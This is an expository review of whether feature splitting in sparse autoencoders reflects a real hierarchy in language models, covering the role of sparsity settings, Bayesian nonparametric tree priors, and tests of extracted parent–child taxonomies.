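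Peng and colleagues searched the same dictionary for other pairs that behave this way, requiring the parent to be active on at least about 70% of the child's inputs and the child to be active on at most half of the parent's. They found 114,762 parent–child pairs, some of which form a chain from "Food" to "Potatoes" to "Hash browns".

There is much less evidence for the full disappearance and return. Peng and colleagues plotted scores for 25 first letters in the Gemini model and report further U-shaped curves, but they don't say how many. Scores averaged over all categories generally rise with width, without a clear dip in the middle. Both models produce embeddings as their final output. No later layer computes with them, so these experiments can't show whether a model uses a hierarchy in its computation. They also don't show whether the same pattern holds for the token-by-token activations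 inside a language model, which most research on splitting has studied.

### Width or sparsity?

The widest dictionaries in these experiments also had more active latents per input. SAEs with up to 4,096 latents had 32 active, those with 8,192 to 32,768 had 64, and the two widest had 128. When Peng and colleagues gave narrower dictionaries 128 active latents, the dip in the score for "a" disappeared.

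The parent could stay in a narrower dictionary if enough latents could be active at once, so its loss in the U-shape was mainly a result of sparsity, not width. Peng and colleagues likewise conclude that splitting may come mostly from too strict a limit on active latents. The control covered widths 512, 4,096 and 32,768 but not 2,048, so it could have missed a brief dip there.

The role of sparsity also explains how a parent can return even though Dorrell showed that a dictionary trained with an L1 penalty can't stably keep a parent alongside its children. The SAEs of Peng and colleagues have no L1 term, so an active parent incurs no penalty as long as one of the k places is available for it. The same model's parents could therefore be visible in a TopK dictionary and hidden in an L1 dictionary.

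However, raising the number of active latents to 128 reduced the share of persistent Gemini latents at width 4,096 from 72.6% to 58.7%, and persistence fell in five of the six dictionaries that the researchers compared in this way. The theory assumes a single correct number K for all widths, so it doesn't explain why latents in narrow dictionaries should persist better when fewer are active. Perhaps a narrow dictionary lacks most of the features present in an input, so training puts the extra active latents to less stable uses.

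The theory also predicts that if latents for related concepts have similar directions because each contains the parent, the similarity should vanish once the parent has its own latent. Among 22 Gemini latents for openings that begin with "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 at width 32,768 to 0.008 at width 131,072. On this account, the clusters of similar directions that Bricken and colleagues observed show that the dictionary has not yet separated the parent from its children.

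But very wide dictionaries can have such clusters too. In an SAE with 34 million latents for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge is close to latents for Alcatraz and other places in San Francisco. Peng and colleagues infer that this SAE has too few active latents. That may be right, but anyone could explain away any cluster this way unless there is an independent way to find the right number of active latents.

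### Finding the right number of active latents

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied what happens when an SAE has the wrong average number of active latents. They generated data from five features with perpendicular directions, with an average of two present at a time. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an average of two active latents learned all five features correctly. With an average of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each acquired a positive component of the first feature, even though training started from the correct solution. When the correlation was negative, the component was also negative.

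None of these features was nested in another, so a shortage of active latents can produce blends without a hierarchy. Training an SAE to minimize reconstruction error encourages this blending. In a larger test with 50 features, an average of 11 were present at a time, but the SAE could activate only 5 latents. The correct dictionary had a mean squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained dictionary with blended latents. Researchers who compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct at a given sparsity would therefore reject the correct dictionary.

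Too many active latents also caused mixing but left many latents correct, whereas too few damaged every latent. The damage from too few was hard to undo. An SAE that began training with two active latents and gradually moved to the correct 11 still ended with many wrong latents, while one that began with 20 and moved to 11 recovered fully.

To find the right number of active latents, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of latent directions. Blending the same feature into many latents makes their directions more alike, so the average should be lowest when blending is least. In the artificial data, the average was lowest at the true number. For Gemma 2 2B, the number chosen this way coincided with the best performance at identifying known concepts from a few latents. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too few active latents.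 If so, much of the splitting in the literature is suspect as evidence about models.

The method works best if the model's own features are close to perpendicular, as they were in the artificial data. If a model represents related concepts with similar directions, choosing the dictionary whose directions are least similar could hide the relation. The same problem would arise with a continuous feature, because its neighbouring values have similar directions.

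Peng and colleagues reply that atomic features can also account for continuous shapes. They took twelve latents related to months in the widest Gemini dictionary and recorded how strongly each one fired on the 366 dates of the year, ignoring the latents' directions. These strengths were enough to reproduce the curved arrangement of the dates. But latents that tile a circle would also fire in an overlapping sequence, so this result is compatible with both views.

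### Latents that come apart

Leask and colleagues studied SAEs for GPT-2 Small and reached a very different conclusion. They argue that no SAE width provides canonical units, meaning a set of units that is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further.

They tested completeness by stitching, which moves latents from a wider SAE into a narrower one. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE half as wide. Adding all 657 to the narrower SAE reduced its squared error by almost 10%. They then replaced groups of latents in the narrower SAE with their matches from the wider one, which usually reduced the number of active latents. By repeating the two steps, they converted an SAE with 768 latents into one with 12,288. These results fit the theory of Peng and colleagues, which predicts that narrow dictionaries lack the rarer features.

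The evidence that latents divide further is harder to reconcile with this view. It comes from the meta-SAE, a second SAE that Leask and colleagues trained on the latent directions of a wide one. The meta-SAE decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital "E". To check that such parts were meaningful, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents the parts belonged to. It answered correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width to the meta-SAE. So the wide dictionary still contained the broad features of narrow dictionaries, but as components of its latents rather than as separate latents.

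This is what the theory predicts for a dictionary with too few active latents, and these SAEs may well have had too few. Leask and colleagues trained them all with the same sparsity penalty, and the average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44 while the width increased 128-fold. If the penalty produced the Einstein latent, SAEs of the same width with more active latents should have separate latents for "scientist" and "German" that fire together on Einstein. One could also train a meta-SAE on the widest Gemini dictionary, which it should fail to decompose if the dictionary's directions are atomic. Until someone runs these tests, the Einstein latent is evidence that latents aren't atomic in practice, but not that the model lacks atomic features.

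### Different starts, different latents

A theory of fixed features also has to explain why SAEs trained on the same data often learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same latent in the other SAE. For Pythia 160M, a small open language model, the two SAEs had 32,768 latents each and shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, the two SAEs had 131,072 latents each and shared 30%. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and some of these were easy to interpret.

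The share of matching latents fell as the width increased, and Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs diverge as they grow. But the number of matching latents can rise even as their share falls. In Peng and colleagues' Gemini dictionaries, 470 latents matched across random starts at width 512, 3,564 at width 4,096 and 17,856 at width 32,768. One would expect this if wider dictionaries recover more of a fixed set and fill their remaining latents in ways that depend on chance.

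Other details fit the theory less well. In Pythia, the most frequently active latents tended to be shared and the rarest tended not to be, as the theory predicts, but many unshared latents fired more often than shared ones. Allowing more active latents also reduced the overlap between starts. If SAEs missed the model's features mainly because too few latents were active, allowing more should have increased the overlap, at least until there were too many.

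SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more closely. Leask and colleagues found close matches for 94% of latents between their GPT-2 SAEs of equal width. However, agreement between dictionaries doesn't show that their latents correspond to the model's features. If the training objective favoured the same blends of features every time, the dictionaries would agree with each other but all lack the same parent features.

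## Do Bayesian nonparametric models find a tree?

The tree a researcher infers from a set of dictionaries depends on their widths, the sparsity setting, the random initialization and the rule for linking latents. Bayesian nonparametric statistics offers a more direct approach. The researcher defines a probability distribution over possible structures, such as trees with any number of branches, and then calculates which of them the data support. The structure can grow with the data, so the researcher doesn't have to fix the number of concepts in advance.

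No published study appears to have used Bayesian nonparametric models to test whether feature splitting reflects a hierarchy. The evidence about how they behave comes mostly from text, lists of animals and simulated data, with some from recent work that treats SAE training as Bayesian inference. These models can recover a real tree, but they also return a tree when there is none, so the evidence for a hierarchy depends on how well a tree fits the data compared with other structures.

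### Groups without a fixed number

A Bayesian model starts from a prior, which gives each possible structure a probability before anyone looks at the data. The likelihood is how probable the data would be under a given structure. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, the probability of each structure given the data.

For sorting items into groups, a common prior is the Chinese restaurant process. According to Griffiths and Ghahramani (2011), in *The Indian Buffet Process*, its name comes from the apparently infinite capacity of Chinese restaurants in San Francisco. Customers (the items) enter one at a time and choose tables (the groups). When the n-th customer arrives and table i already has nᵢ people, the probabilities are

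P(join table i) = nᵢ/(n − 1 + γ)

P(start a new table) = γ/(n − 1 + γ)

If γ is 1 and nine people sit at tables of six and three, the tenth joins the larger table with probability 60%, joins the smaller one with probability 30%, and starts a new table with probability 10%. Large tables therefore tend to get larger, but new tables keep forming. The probability of the final arrangement depends only on the table sizes, not on the order in which people arrive.

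*Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues, 2022) gives the expected number of groups as the sum of γ/(γ + i − 1) over all items i. The table shows this number for two values of γ. The last row is for 8 billion items, the number of activation vectors on which Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs.

| Items | Expected groups, γ = 1 | Expected groups, γ = 1,000 |
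|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2 | 95 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 2,398 |
| 8 billion | 23.4 | 15,895 |

Under this prior, more data means more groups, much as a wider dictionary means more latents. Whoever sets γ also largely sets the scale. To expect about as many groups as there are latents in a dictionary of 16,384, one would need a γ of roughly 1,000. (The comparison is loose, because each item here belongs to one group, while many latents can fire on the same input.)

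### Paths down a tree

*The Nested Chinese Restaurant Process and Bayesian Nonparametric Inference of Topic Hierarchies* (Blei, Griffiths and Jordan, 2007) extended this prior to trees. In the nested version, each table has a card with the name of another restaurant, and no two cards name the same restaurant. A tourist chooses a table in the first restaurant, and each evening after that goes to the restaurant named on the last table's card and chooses a table there. The tourist's choices form a path down a tree with no limit on its depth or number of branches.

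Suppose nine texts have already followed paths, six to a branch for animals and three to a branch for science. Of the six, four went on to dogs and two to cats. If γ is 1, the tenth text goes to animals with probability 6/10 and from there to dogs with probability 4/7, so it has a 34% chance of following this path. It has a 9% chance of going to animals and starting a new branch there.

To model documents, Blei and colleagues gave each node of the tree a topic, a probability distribution over words. The model assigns each document one path through the tree and draws each of its words from one of the topics on that path. For instance, in an abstract about the maximum-flow problem in computer science, the fitted model assigned "the" to the root, "algorithm" to the second level, and "vertex" to the third.

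A parent in this model contains what its documents have in common, whereas a parent in ordinary hierarchical clustering summarizes everything below it. The shared-content parent is closer to the hierarchy in feature splitting, where the vector for a labrador is the sum of a general "dog" component and a more specific one. A summary would be closer to the blended latents that Chanin and colleagues found in narrow dictionaries.

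Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, so Blei and colleagues approximated it with Gibbs sampling. The algorithm takes one document out of the tree. For every existing path and every possible new branch, it multiplies the path's prior probability by the probability of the document's words on that path. It puts the document back on a path drawn at random in proportion to these products, then reassigns each word to a level in a similar way. After many rounds over all documents, the trees it produces approximate the posterior, and Blei and colleagues report the most probable one.

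### Trees inferred from text

Blei and colleagues first tested the method on ten artificial collections with known three-level trees. Each collection had 100 documents of 250 words. The method recovered the trees with only two errors. It put a single path in the wrong place in one collection, and in another it found a tree with a higher posterior probability than the true one, which can happen when data are limited.

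This was a favourable test. The data came from the same kind of model that the researchers then fitted, and the topics probably had few words in common. All ten collections had a tree, so the experiment doesn't show what the method does when there is none.

The trees look sensible on real text. Given 536 abstracts from the *Journal of the ACM*, a computer science journal, the method put words such as "the" and "of" at the root. The next level separated fields such as databases, algorithms, programming languages and networking, and the third level divided these fields further. Collections from a psychology journal and a general science journal produced trees that matched the main divisions of those subjects.

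The size of these trees depends heavily on the settings. Blei and colleagues limited all three to three levels and used a smaller γ for the largest collection to keep its tree to a reasonable size. The computer science abstracts gave 25 topics with the three-level limit, and about 140 when the researchers removed the limit and inferred the settings from the data. The order from general to specific is also partly built into the model. Every document's path includes the root, so the most useful topic there is one that helps explain all documents.

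A comparison with a flat model is more informative. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) also describes documents as mixtures of topics, but it has no tree, and a document can combine any topics. Blei and colleagues fitted both models to part of the computer science abstracts and measured the probability each assigned to the rest. With similar numbers of topics, in a range around 140, the tree model predicted the unseen abstracts significantly better. Such a test can justify a tree prior by showing that it improves prediction of unseen data, which a diagram of related topics cannot show.

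Blei and colleagues expect the result to reverse on large collections, where LDA could use many more topics and its greater flexibility would help. The tree restricts which topics can occur together, which helps most when there is little data to learn the combinations from. So even if a model's features were nested, a flat description might predict billions of activation vectors better. Blei and colleagues also estimated the probabilities with a harmonic mean of samples, which a few unusual samples can dominate.

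Even if the tree model clearly fits text better than other models do, that is evidence only about text. To learn about a network, one would have to fit the tree model to the network's activations and compare it with suitable alternatives.

### A flat prior with overlapping properties

LDA needs a fixed number of topics. Griffiths and Ghahramani's Indian buffet process is a prior with no hierarchy and no such limit. Customers stand for items and dishes for properties, and each customer can take several dishes. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, averaging α. The i-th customer takes each previously tried dish with probability m/i, where m is the number of earlier customers who took it, and then tries a random number of new dishes, averaging α/i.

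This resembles the pattern of active latents in an SAE. Each item has α properties on average, which corresponds to L0, and the expected total number of properties for N items is α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N). If α is 50, the expected total is about 489 for 10,000 items and 1,169 for 8 billion. This total also grows with the data, but in its basic form the prior fits wide dictionaries poorly, because they have far more latents at the same L0.

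This prior contains no tree, because each property's pattern is independent of the others. Properties can still be nested, but only by coincidence. Suppose one property is present on 1,000 of 10,000 inputs and another on 100. All patterns with 100 inputs are equally probable under the prior, so the chance that all 100 fall among the other property's 1,000 is about 10⁻¹⁰². Under a tree prior, such nesting is common. If we could directly observe which features are present on each input, nested features would therefore be overwhelming evidence for a tree prior over this one.

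But ruling out independence doesn't establish a tree, because two features that often occur together, without either implying the other, would also be very improbable under the Indian buffet process. A fair comparison needs a flat model that allows correlations. Otherwise, a tree could score best merely because it is the only candidate that allows features to be related.

It also matters whether one analyses the pattern of active latents or the activation vectors, because absorption could keep a hierarchy in the activations from showing up in the latents.

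### Trees against rings and chains

Neither of these priors includes a ring. The nested Chinese restaurant process gives all of its probability to trees, so its posterior does too, even for the months of the year. A lack of hierarchy could show up only as a degenerate tree, such as a root with many leaves directly below it. In *Induction as model selection*, Holyoak (2008) comments on a different method and quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who wrote that to detect a phenomenon, we must use a model that at least allows for its existence.

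The method that Holyoak discusses is Kemp and Tenenbaum's structural-form discovery, also from 2008, which lets several kinds of structure compete. The candidates include trees, rings, chains, grids and sets of separate clusters. Each form F has many possible structures S (for example, many different trees), and the method looks for the pair with the highest posterior probability given the data D:

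P(S, F | D) ∝ P(D | S) × P(S | F) × P(F)

P(F) is the prior probability of the form, and P(S | F) divides this probability among the structures that the form allows. The prior favours structures with fewer nodes. It also favours more restrictive forms, because they divide their probability among fewer structures. For example, every chain is a special case of a grid, so a chain scores higher than a more complex grid that fits equally well.

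In *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation* (Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum, 2016), the likelihood P(D | S) is higher when neighbouring objects in the structure have similar attributes. The strength of each connection determines how strongly the connected objects' attributes should correlate, and the method treats each attribute as an independent sample from the resulting distribution.

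Kemp and Tenenbaum's method mostly chose the forms people would expect: a tree for animals, a ring for colours, a chain for the voting records of Supreme Court justices, and separate clusters for friendships among prisoners.

This method could help distinguish a hierarchy from a continuous feature. Suppose the objects are the twelve months, and each month's attributes are the entries of its average activation vector. On an evenly spaced ring, February should be as similar to March as to January. In a tree with seasons as parents, February should be closer to January, because both belong to winter and March belongs to spring. Unlike ordinary clustering, this method could select the ring if it fit the activations better.

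However, the preferred form also depends on the number of attributes. Holyoak reports that the method first divided the animals into unconnected clusters, then switched to a tree when it had more attributes for each animal. This could be a serious problem with activations, because the months may vary in only a few dimensions while their vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries. If the method counted each entry as independent evidence, it could turn a slight preference for one form into near certainty.

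Real structures may also fit none of the candidates exactly. Lake and colleagues note that people's reasoning about animals depends on habitat and size as well as biological descent, so a single tree can't explain it. Their alternative, structural sparsity, considers every possible graph and lowers a graph's score by a fixed amount for each connection. When they generated data from a ring, a tree and a ring of trees, the method recovered each graph in all ten runs. With data on 33 animals and 102 attributes, it found a mainly biological tree with extra connections between distant branches.

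This flexibility would be useful for language models, where the simple forms may be mixed. For example, if the weekdays form a ring below a general concept, a method limited to either a pure tree or a pure ring would miss part of the structure.

Even when a method finds the right form, that form may not exist explicitly in the system that produced the data. Kemp and Tenenbaum's method found a dominance order in the interactions of a troop of monkeys, but Holyoak doubts that the monkeys represent it explicitly. Similarly, a tree might be the best description of a network's activations even if no later layer uses the relation between parents and children.

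### More groups than the data contain

Nonparametric models can overcount groups even in very simple cases, so a concept may have fewer parts than the branches a model divides it into. *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) fits a Dirichlet process mixture to data from a single bell curve. The mixture uses the Chinese restaurant process as its prior and gives each group its own bell curve. As the number of data points grows, the posterior probability that there is one group goes to zero.

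This happens because there are many ways to set a few items apart without making the fit much worse. With γ = 1, the prior probability that all n items form one group is 1/n. The probability that one item is alone and the rest form one group is slightly higher, 1/(n − 1), because any of the n items could be the one set apart. Separating an item hardly worsens the fit, since its new group can have its centre near that item. In a large sample, the separation lowers the probability of the data by a factor of at most about 1.4. This alone prevents the posterior probability of one group from approaching 1. Setting apart two, three or more items adds more possibilities, and their combined weight grows without limit as the sample grows.

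*Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) proves more generally that, for a wide range of such models, the posterior does not converge to the true number of groups. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) extends the result to further priors. These theorems concern flat groupings, but the nested process applies the same rule at every node, so the inferred trees are likely to have surplus branches too.

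The problem may be mild in practice if the model otherwise fits. In simulations, Chaumeny and colleagues found that Dirichlet process mixtures overestimated the number of groups only to a limited degree, and that a good summary of the posterior might correct this. Putting a prior directly on the number of groups also gives the right number with enough data, if the groups have the assumed shape. Ignoring very small groups often helps too, but Miller and Harrison point out that this abandons the model. It would also work poorly for SAEs, because a rare feature would appear as a very small group.

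Overcounting is much worse when the model assumes the wrong shape for the groups. Chaumeny and colleagues found considerable overestimation in this case, even with a prior on the number of groups. They also cite a proof that, for many common models, the estimated number of groups then keeps increasing as more data are added. The fitted distribution can still become very accurate, because many small groups together can approximate almost any shape.

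Most mixture models represent each group as an oval cloud of points. If the activations for a concept form a ring or a curve instead, the model would cover them with more and more clouds as the sample grows, and a tree prior would arrange those clouds into branches. A Bayesian model could therefore split a continuous feature for much the same reason an SAE does, and the number of branches would be weak evidence of how many concepts the network has.

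### From text to activations

SAEs already contain a prior, though few researchers describe them that way. Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, derived the usual SAE loss from a version of LDA for vectors. In their model, each vector is the sum of many small contributions. Each contribution comes from one topic and points roughly in that topic's direction. In the limit of very many, very small contributions, the most probable explanation of a vector x is the one that minimises

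‖x − x̂‖²/(2σ²) + β(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₙ(x))

where σ² is the variance of the noise and 1/β is the expected total strength of the topics. Multiplying this by 2σ² gives the loss of an SAE with an L1 penalty, where λ = 2σ²β. Choosing a larger λ is thus equivalent to assuming more noise or weaker activations.

The derivation assumes that the strengths of different topics are independent once the overall mixture is fixed. An ordinary SAE therefore has a flat prior, which nested features violate. From this perspective, fitting a flat model to nested features should produce absorption and some splitting. The loss also doesn't penalize adding a latent to the dictionary, whereas the Chinese restaurant process gives a new group a low initial probability. This may be partly why an SAE can keep splitting until every input has its own latent.

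One could test for a hierarchy by keeping Girrbach and Akata's likelihood and changing the prior. A tree version would model each activation vector as the sum of the directions along a path, such as "animal", "dog" and "labrador", plus noise. A flat version would let any directions occur together. One could then fit both versions to some of the activation vectors and compare the probabilities they assign to the rest.

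Limiting each vector to a single path would be too restrictive, though, because the vector for one token can carry information about its spelling, its grammar and the subject of the text. The tree model could then do worse than a flat one even if the features were nested. Blei and colleagues suggest letting a document follow several paths, and a fair test would probably need to allow the same for each vector.

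A simpler option is to treat each latent as a word and each text as a document. Girrbach and Akata cite Zheng and colleagues (2025), who feed SAE latents into existing topic models this way. One could replace those models with the nested model, but it would inherit any absorption in the dictionary.

The closest precedent for a tree prior on a neural network's internal vectors is *Nonparametric Variational Auto-encoders for Hierarchical Representation Learning* (Goyal, Hu and colleagues, 2017), which combined the nested Chinese restaurant process with an autoencoder that compresses each part of a video into a vector. Each node of the tree has a centre, which the prior places near its parent's centre, and each vector lies near the centre of a leaf. The estimated centre of a leaf is a weighted average of its parent's centre and the vectors assigned to it. If vectors vary as much around their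 leaf's centre as leaf centres vary around their parent's, a leaf with one vector is centred halfway between the parent's centre and that vector, while a leaf with nine is centred nine tenths of the way from the parent's centre to the vectors' average.

The method found interpretable hierarchies of activities and grouped videos more accurately than simpler priors did. But Goyal and colleagues trained the autoencoder together with the tree, which encouraged the vectors to fit a tree. A good fit is therefore partly a result of the training, as it is with the penalty in Luo and colleagues' hierarchical SAE. A test of an existing language model would have to leave its activations unchanged and fit only the tree.

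Other recent work changes the SAE's prior without adding a tree. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) puts independent priors on the strengths, so its dictionary is still flat. *Priors in Time* (2025) argues that SAEs wrongly treat successive tokens as independent and assume each needs about the same number of active latents. If a model's activations require more, the SAE loses some of their local geometry. The paper suggests that feature splitting may be an example of this loss.

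*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) provides the best evidence that the prior affects fragmentation. Vision models divide an image into patches, and an ordinary SAE explains each patch separately, so shuffling the patches would not change its loss. As a result, several latents may each cover part of one object. Mencattini and colleagues replaced this independence assumption with a prior under which neighbouring patches tend to share latents, while a second component represents local details such as boundaries.

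On artificial data, the new prior improved the recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 settings. On activations from the vision model DINOv2, its latents matched whole regions and recognisable concepts better but reconstructed fine spatial detail worse. The new prior had an advantage on the artificial data, which had the spatial structure it assumes. The study also examines fragmentation across space, not across dictionary widths. Still, the results show that a mismatch between the prior and the data can split a single concept, which makes it more plausible that a flat prior does the same to nested concepts.

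Computing time may be one reason nobody has tried a nested prior on a language model's activations. Blei and colleagues' sampler needed about 0.001 seconds per computer science abstract in each round, and they ran it for 10,000 rounds. At that speed, 100,000 activation vectors would take about 12 days and 8 billion would take about 2,500 years. Current hardware is much faster, but the tree would also be much larger. The sampler was six times slower per abstract on their largest collection. Goyal and colleagues instead used variational inference, which replaces sampling with optimisation, on a limited tree that gains and loses branches during training.

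A smaller test would be much easier to run. Words grouped by their opening letters form a known hierarchy, and a few thousand of them would be enough to compare a tree with flat and correlated alternatives. Months and weekdays would add cases where a ring is a plausible structure. The test would also need data without a hierarchy, to measure how often the comparison favors a tree anyway.

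## Do the extracted parent–child pairs form a sound taxonomy?

Fitting competing models to the activations would be the most thorough test, but there are simpler ways to check an extracted hierarchy. One comes from numerical taxonomy, which classifies organisms by measured similarities. Its standard methods return a tree for any data, so biologists measure how much the tree distorts the similarities it came from. A hierarchy of latents has to meet further conditions. If a labrador is a kind of dog, the labrador latent should be more specific than the dog latent and should fire only when the dog latent does. The hierarchies extracted from SAEs usually meet some of these conditions and fail others.

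### A tree for the twelve months

Hierarchical clustering starts with each item in its own group and keeps merging the two closest groups until only one remains. In a common version, average linkage, the distance between two groups is the average distance between their members. The height of a merge is the distance between the two groups being merged. *Ultrametric Component Analysis with Application to Analysis of Text and of Emotion* (2013) explains that the cophenetic distance between two items in the finished tree is the height of the smallest group that contains both, or informally the distance to their closest common ancestor.

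Tree distances always satisfy the ultrametric inequality. For any three items a, b and c,

d(a, c) ≤ max(d(a, b), d(b, c))

so the two largest of the three distances must be equal. Animals fit this pattern if labradors and poodles are close to each other and equally far from cats. Months on a circle do not. If we measure distance in steps around the circle, January and March are 2 apart, but February is only 1 away from each.

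Average linkage returns a tree for the months anyway. All neighbouring months are 1 apart, so it could start by pairing January with February, March with April, and so on. The six pairs would then merge into three groups of four months at a height of 2. The three groups are equally far apart and would merge at a height of 3.875.

| Months | Distance on the circle | Distance in the tree |
|---|---|---|
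| January and February | 1 | 1 |
| February and March | 1 | 2 |
| April and May | 1 | 3.875 |
| January and July | 6 | 3.875 |

In this tree, April is as far from May as January is from July. The cophenetic correlation measures the overall distortion. *Versatile linkage* (2019) defines it as the Pearson correlation between the original distances and the tree distances, so a perfect tree scores 1. This tree scores 0.63, or 0.68 if we use straight-line distances between the points.

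If the procedure starts by pairing February with March, it returns a different tree, in which April and May are a pair. This tree fits the circle exactly as well as the first, so the score of 0.63 shouldn't be read as moderate evidence of a tree. The correlation between the distances in the two trees is only 0.28, which means the trees barely agree. This correlation is the most widely used way to compare clusterings, according to *Ultrametric Component Analysis with Application to Analysis of Text and of Emotion*. If the months formed real groups, the procedure would return the same tree wherever it started.

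Researchers often use the coefficient only to choose among linkage methods. *A Data Mining Approach for Detecting Collusion in Unproctored Online Exams* (2023), which clusters students by how they took an exam, warns that clustering imposes a hierarchy that may not exist in the data. It compares the coefficients of three linkage methods and chooses average linkage, which fits slightly better than the runner-up. This comparison identifies the least distorted of the three trees but doesn't test whether the data are hierarchical.

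Features with no hierarchy can also satisfy the ultrametric inequality. Twelve perpendicular directions of length one do so exactly, because they are all √2 apart. The correlation is then undefined because the distances don't vary. Real dictionaries contain many nearly perpendicular directions, and tiny differences between them could determine which ones merge first. A tree is meaningful only if items are also clearly closer within groups than between them.

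### When one latent fires inside another

In a clustering tree, a parent is just the point where two groups merge. In an SAE, it is a latent with activations of its own, so researchers usually look for parents by comparing when latents fire. In *Tree SAE*, Cao and colleagues write the usual criterion, activation coverage, as

(inputs on which p and c both fire) / (inputs on which c fires) > τ

where p is the parent, c is the child, and τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses.

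With a threshold below 1, these links don't necessarily form a taxonomy. In a taxonomy, if labradors are dogs and dogs are animals, then labradors are animals. But suppose an animal latent fires on 900 of the 1,000 inputs that activate a dog latent, and the dog latent fires on 90 of the 100 inputs that activate a labrador latent. Both links have 90% coverage, but all 90 of those labrador inputs could be among the 100 dog inputs on which the animal latent doesn't fire, so the animal latent might not fire on any labradors. The top and bottom of a chain of links therefore need to be checked directly against each other.

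Cao and colleagues found two other problems in SAEs for GPT-2 Small. First, one latent fired on 20% of tokens and had no recognisable meaning, but many interpretable latents fired only when it did, so it would count as the parent of them all. Second, the time latent was active whenever a latent for words like "Republican" and "Democrat" was. The time latent fired strongly on words such as "today" and "morning" but only weakly on the political ones. Coverage counts any activation above zero, so the political latent gets a perfect score as a child of the time latent.

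Their solution is to add a second condition, based on directions. The reconstruction score of a pair is

S(p, c) = min(d\* · d_c, d\* · d_p)

Here d_p and d_c are the directions of the parent and child latents, and d\* is the direction of the child's concept in the model's activations. A linear probe trained to distinguish the tokens that activate the child latent from all other tokens gives d\*. All three directions have length one, so each product is a cosine similarity. Taking the smaller product requires both latents to help represent the concept.

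Suppose again that a labrador's activation vector is the sum of equal, perpendicular components for "dog" and "labrador". If the parent latent points along the first component and the child latent along the second, each has a similarity of 0.71 with d\*, so the pair scores 0.71. The time latent has low similarity to the direction for political words, so that pair scores much lower despite its perfect coverage.

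The new score can't replace coverage, though. If the labrador latent has absorbed the dog component, it points along the whole sum and has a similarity of 1 with d\*. The pair still scores 0.71, even if the dog latent never fires on labradors. In Cao and colleagues' own dictionary, a latent for the prefixes "Mon" and "Poly" matches the probe for Monday slightly better than the time latent does, so the prefix latent would be the better parent by direction alone.

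Even together, the two conditions don't test whether the inputs on which the child latent fires form a concept, because the probe learns its direction from those same inputs. If the child is an arbitrary piece of a continuous feature, the probe will find the direction of that piece, and a broad latent that covers it would pass both tests as its parent.

### Building the hierarchy into the dictionary

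Several designs train the dictionary to contain parent–child pairs instead of searching for them afterwards. Cao and colleagues assign each latent in their Tree SAE to a layer and, below the top layer, usually to a parent in an earlier layer. A child can fire only when its parent does, so coverage is always 100%. The training loss adds up the reconstruction errors of the first layer alone, the first two layers together, and so on. A parent therefore has to approximate the child's inputs before the child adds detail, which pulls the parent's direction towards the child's concept. Cao and colleagues show that, for a simplified pair of latents, this rules out a parent unrelated to that concept. Training thus produces both properties they use to recognise a good pair.

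The Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced, has no parents assigned in advance. Its latents have a fixed order, and its loss adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries:

loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents only. Suppose the dog latent is among the first 2,048 and the labrador latent comes later. If the labrador latent took over the dog component, the first 2,048 latents would have to reconstruct labradors without it, and the error would be large. This gives the dog latent a reason to keep firing on labradors.

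Bussmann and colleagues tested the design on artificial data with a known tree of features. An ordinary SAE absorbed the parents, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the true features almost exactly. In Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, compared with 0.49 for an otherwise similar SAE. It explained 70% of the variance in the activations, and the other SAE explained 72%. The design can therefore preserve a parent that exists. But the order of the latents is weak evidence that the early ones are parents. The first latents must remove as much error as possible on their own, so training would put common features first even if the features had no hierarchy and differed only in frequency.

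Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, changed the encoder instead. Their matching-pursuit SAE picks the direction that best matches the activation vector, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats the process on what remains for a set number of steps. They were motivated by a property they call conditional orthogonality, in which directions on different levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular but siblings may overlap. Of the designs they tested on artificial trees with similar siblings, including Matryoshka SAEs, only theirs preserved the relations both within and between levels.

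After each step of matching pursuit, the remainder is exactly perpendicular to the direction the encoder just picked. This is true of any vector, including one from data without a hierarchy, so a sequence of nearly perpendicular latents is little evidence about the model. The procedure also doesn't prevent absorption. If a vector contains "dog" with strength 1 and "labrador" with strength 0.5, its match with the dog direction is 1, but its match with a combined direction is 1.12. An encoder with the combined direction in its dictionary will pick it first, leaving no remainder for the dog latent. In tests by Cao and colleagues, matching-pursuit SAEs had more splitting and absorption than ordinary TopK SAEs, although they reconstructed the activations best.

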